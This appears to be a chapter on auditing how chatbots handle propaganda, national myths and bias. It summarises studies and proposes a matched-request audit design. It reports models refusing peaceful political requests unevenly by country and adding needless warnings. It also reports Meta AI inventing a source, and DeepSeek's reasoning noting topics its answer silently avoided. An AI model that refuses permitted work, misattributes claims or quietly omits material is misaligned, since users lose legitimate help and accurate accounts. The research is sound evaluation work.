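Chatbots do better when someone simply asks them whether a story is true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The two organisations chose 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies since December 2025. In July 2026, they asked six popular chatbots with internet access two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true.

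On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. For example, when the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery, every chatbot challenged the premise. Russia had shelled the monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets had blamed Ukraine. The chatbots also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

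An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. A label saying that a founding legend is not strictly true also comes too late if it follows several pages that read like history.

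Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. This is a fair objection to treating the results as an everyday error rate. The experiment also tested only sincere assertions, so it doesn't show what the same chatbots would write if a ministry commissioned a chapter blaming Ukraine for the monastery. The results do suggest that a pupil who doubted the chapter would have a good chance of getting the truth from a chatbot.

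### Do models treat nations alike?

A model could get most histories right and still be unfair if it repeated one country's myths and corrected another's. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) looked for a simple form of this bias in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In March 2025, they asked four models to rate countries and world leaders from 1 to 5.

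The results were mixed. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, and its responses were even more favorable to Xi and China in Chinese. But it rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi. Mistral, a French model, didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did.

The researchers then instructed DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a particular opinion of a leader and asked how far they agreed with false statements about that leader. A more favourable opinion made both models more likely to accept glorifying falsehoods, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. Their acceptance of falsehoods that attacked the leader often changed much less, perhaps because developers train models to avoid abuse. Most unifying stories glorify someone, so safeguards against abuse may not catch them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study used very few statements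 about each leader, and a model that agrees with a falsehood after such an instruction may just be role-playing.

Matched requests test fairness more directly. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Models from Chinese developers refused substantially more often when the setting was China. These models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. A refusal therefore doesn't show that a model is protecting readers from a falsehood.

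In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,600 pairs of requests about invented violations of international law, swapping which country was the aggressor within each pair. They scored each pair of answers for uneven treatment on a 15-point scale. Models often answer inconsistently for reasons unrelated to politics, so the researchers included fictional countries and countries without recent conflicts as a baseline. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension more unevenly than the baseline countries, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Some of the unevenness came from models refusing the task for only one of the two countries.

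The language of a request can also affect the answer. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages. When asked in Russian who invented the radio, the models mentioned Alexander Popov in 85% of answers, compared with about half in other languages. They mentioned Guglielmo Marconi in nearly every answer in every language. Two neighbouring towns that speak different languages could therefore ask the same model about their shared past and get answers that feature different people.

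### Checking models against their developers' rules

These studies apply standards that the researchers chose. A developer could reasonably reply that it never promised to meet them. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, avoid this problem by testing models against their developers' own published rules. Their method has three main steps:

1. Split the document into separate statements about how a model should behave.
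2. Have a language model write requests that test each statement, and keep 20 that range from easy to difficult.
3. Collect the answers and have a judge model decide whether each one follows the statement.

In the main comparison, each developer's models wrote the answers and judged whether they followed that developer's rules. This is a low bar, because a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by its own judgement. Anthropic's models did so 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The rules were older than the ones discussed earlier, and Google's came from a 2022 document about a chatbot called Sparrow, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models. The judging model may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the answer, and so pass a draft that includes an invented handshake.

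Judges can also follow the wording of a rule too closely. One OpenAI rule told models to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic safety advice. The judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could have saved the person's life. A judge applying the hundred-word rule for unifying stories might fail "Our grandparents tell how the leaders swore an oath" because no document records the oath. People would need to check a sample of the verdicts and rewrite the rule where its wording supports a mistaken verdict.

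### An audit for unifying stories

A suitable audit could combine SpecEval's approach with matched requests. It could start with one base request, in which a council supplies the records of 1921 and asks for a booklet saying that both villages voted. The auditors would then change one feature at a time:

- **The kind of myth.** The council asks for the handshake, for an account without the fire and the annexation, for the river legend, or just for something warm. The last version shows whether the model invents anything unprompted.
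- **The frame.** The text goes into a pageant programme, or the council puts "a legend" under the title.
- **The commissioner.** The request comes from an education ministry or from an association of the smaller village's descendants.
- **The country.** The base request sets the town in a fictional country, and two other versions set it in real countries that are rivals.

This makes eleven versions of each story, whereas testing every combination would take 135. But changing one feature at a time would miss a model that was lenient only with ministries in countries its developer wants to please. The auditors should therefore add a few combinations they have particular reason to worry about.

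Changing the country works only because the town and its records are invented. With real events, it can also change whether the claim is true. "The territory joined voluntarily" is false of Hawaii but may be true of somewhere else, so a model that treats the two claims differently could just be accurate. To test real history, the auditors would need pairs of cases with about equally strong evidence.

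Each answer should get at least two scores. One measures what readers would believe if they saw only the finished text, and the other measures whether the model told the commissioner about the problem. Here is how some possible answers to the base request would do:

| What the model does | Would readers be misled? | Does the clerk know? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that both villages voted, with no comment | Yes | No |
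| Writes it, with a note saying the records contradict it | Yes | Yes |
| Writes the true account and explains the change | No | Yes |
| Silently replaces the vote with "the villages came together" | Probably | No |
| Refuses without giving a reason | No text to mislead them | No |

A single pass-or-fail score would hide the difference between the first two rows, which matters a lot if the clerk has misremembered the vote. It would also help to record which words would reach the reader. To test the frame, the auditors could remove the title and the model's introduction, give what remains to people who don't know the town, and ask them whether the smaller village voted. Once the auditors had compared LLM judges' verdicts with these readers' answers, the judges could score the rest of the texts.

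The audit also needs requests that the model ought to fulfil, because a model could avoid misleading readers by refusing everything. These could include a wedding speech, the river legend for a pageant, and a proud but accurate account of an independence movement. The auditors should report how often the model refuses these requests or adds excessive warnings, and whether it does so more often for some nations than for others.

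Historians from each side should write the reference accounts for real events, because the consensus among models' answers may just reflect which side has published more and shouldn't be treated as the truth. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) included a statement about the population of Transylvania, a subject on which Romanians and Hungarians both have national narratives. Answers in Hungarian scored only 0.38 for agreement with the consensus across models and languages.

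A Romanian and a Hungarian historian could instead list the relevant facts separately and then compare lists. If they agree on a claim, the auditors can mark it true or false. If they disagree about the evidence, a model should get credit for telling readers about the dispute. Two historians can't represent every view in their countries and might share an error, but they should catch many omissions that a single author would miss.

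### How many stories?

Suppose a model misleads readers in 20% of its drafts, and the auditors want to estimate this rate to within five percentage points. The usual formula for the number of requests is:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.05^2} \approx 245.9$$

Here *p* is the expected rate, *d* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. The auditors therefore need about 246 requests. These must be independent, so knowing the result for one should not help predict the result for another.

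Repeated requests about the same event aren't independent. If a model sanitizes a massacre in a speech, it will probably sanitize it in a museum label too. Asking about that massacre 246 times would show very precisely how the model handles one massacre. With *m* requests per event, the number of independent requests they are worth is roughly:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The symbol *ρ* measures how similar the results for one event are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the auditors write five requests about each of 50 events, and *ρ* is 0.5. Their 250 requests give only as much information as about 83 independent ones, so the margin of error is almost nine points instead of five. They would need about 148 events to bring it back to five.

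In HistoricalMisinfo, Iran had the highest rate of non-factual answers of any country, at 53%, but all 55 answers were about a single event. Guinea's rate of 38% is much better evidence of a general weakness because it covers 50 events. Guey and colleagues collected 75,896 answers about only 21 disputes. Allowing for this, they estimated that asking in the language associated with an inventor raised the odds that a model would name that inventor by between 33% and 143%.

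Comparing models or countries also takes many stories. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) considered a behaviour that one model shows 30% of the time and another never shows. With a strict threshold to allow for many comparisons, a test would have a 1.7% chance of detecting this difference using 20 matched items and a 92% chance using 50. Rare behaviour is even harder to rule out. A model that invents nothing in drafts for 100 towns might still invent something for almost 4% of towns.

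The proposed audit would send each model 2,706 requests: 246 stories in eleven versions each. A model can answer these quickly, but writing the 246 sets of records and reference accounts would take far longer. It would therefore make sense for several auditors to share the sets, while keeping some secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

### What outsiders cannot see

The calculation assumes that the auditors' stories resemble what people ask for. Only the developers and the businesses that deploy their models can check this. If councils almost always ask for a warm story and hardly ever for one that includes a false vote, a model's habit of inventing handshakes matters more than its willingness to write falsehoods on request. Developers could publish how common each type of request is without revealing anyone's conversations.

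Outsiders also miss most refusals. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, whereas only the user sees a model's refusal. The instructions businesses give models are usually hidden too. An auditor who tests a model without those instructions might find that it mentions the annexation, even though the same model leaves it out when instructed to stay positive in a writing tool for local governments.

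A clear pattern in models' answers may have several explanations. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports similar patterns across 37 countries. The researchers think state-controlled media in the training data are partly responsible, but they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that this is hard to establish because commercial models are opaque. They had to combine several studies, none of which could prove it alone.

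A model's written reasoning sometimes hints at what its answer leaves out. Chang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's reasoning about Xi mentioned avoiding sensitive topics that didn't come up in its final answer. Other models show less of their reasoning. When Jalal-Kamali pressed GPT-5 to explain its reasoning, it gave the answer but not the reasoning on 99 of 100 items.

Not even the developer knows what happens after the clerk copies the draft. The council may correct the false sentence, or delete the model's warning and print the rest. To find out, researchers would need some councils to share the drafts and the printed booklets, and would then have to ask residents what they believe about 1921.
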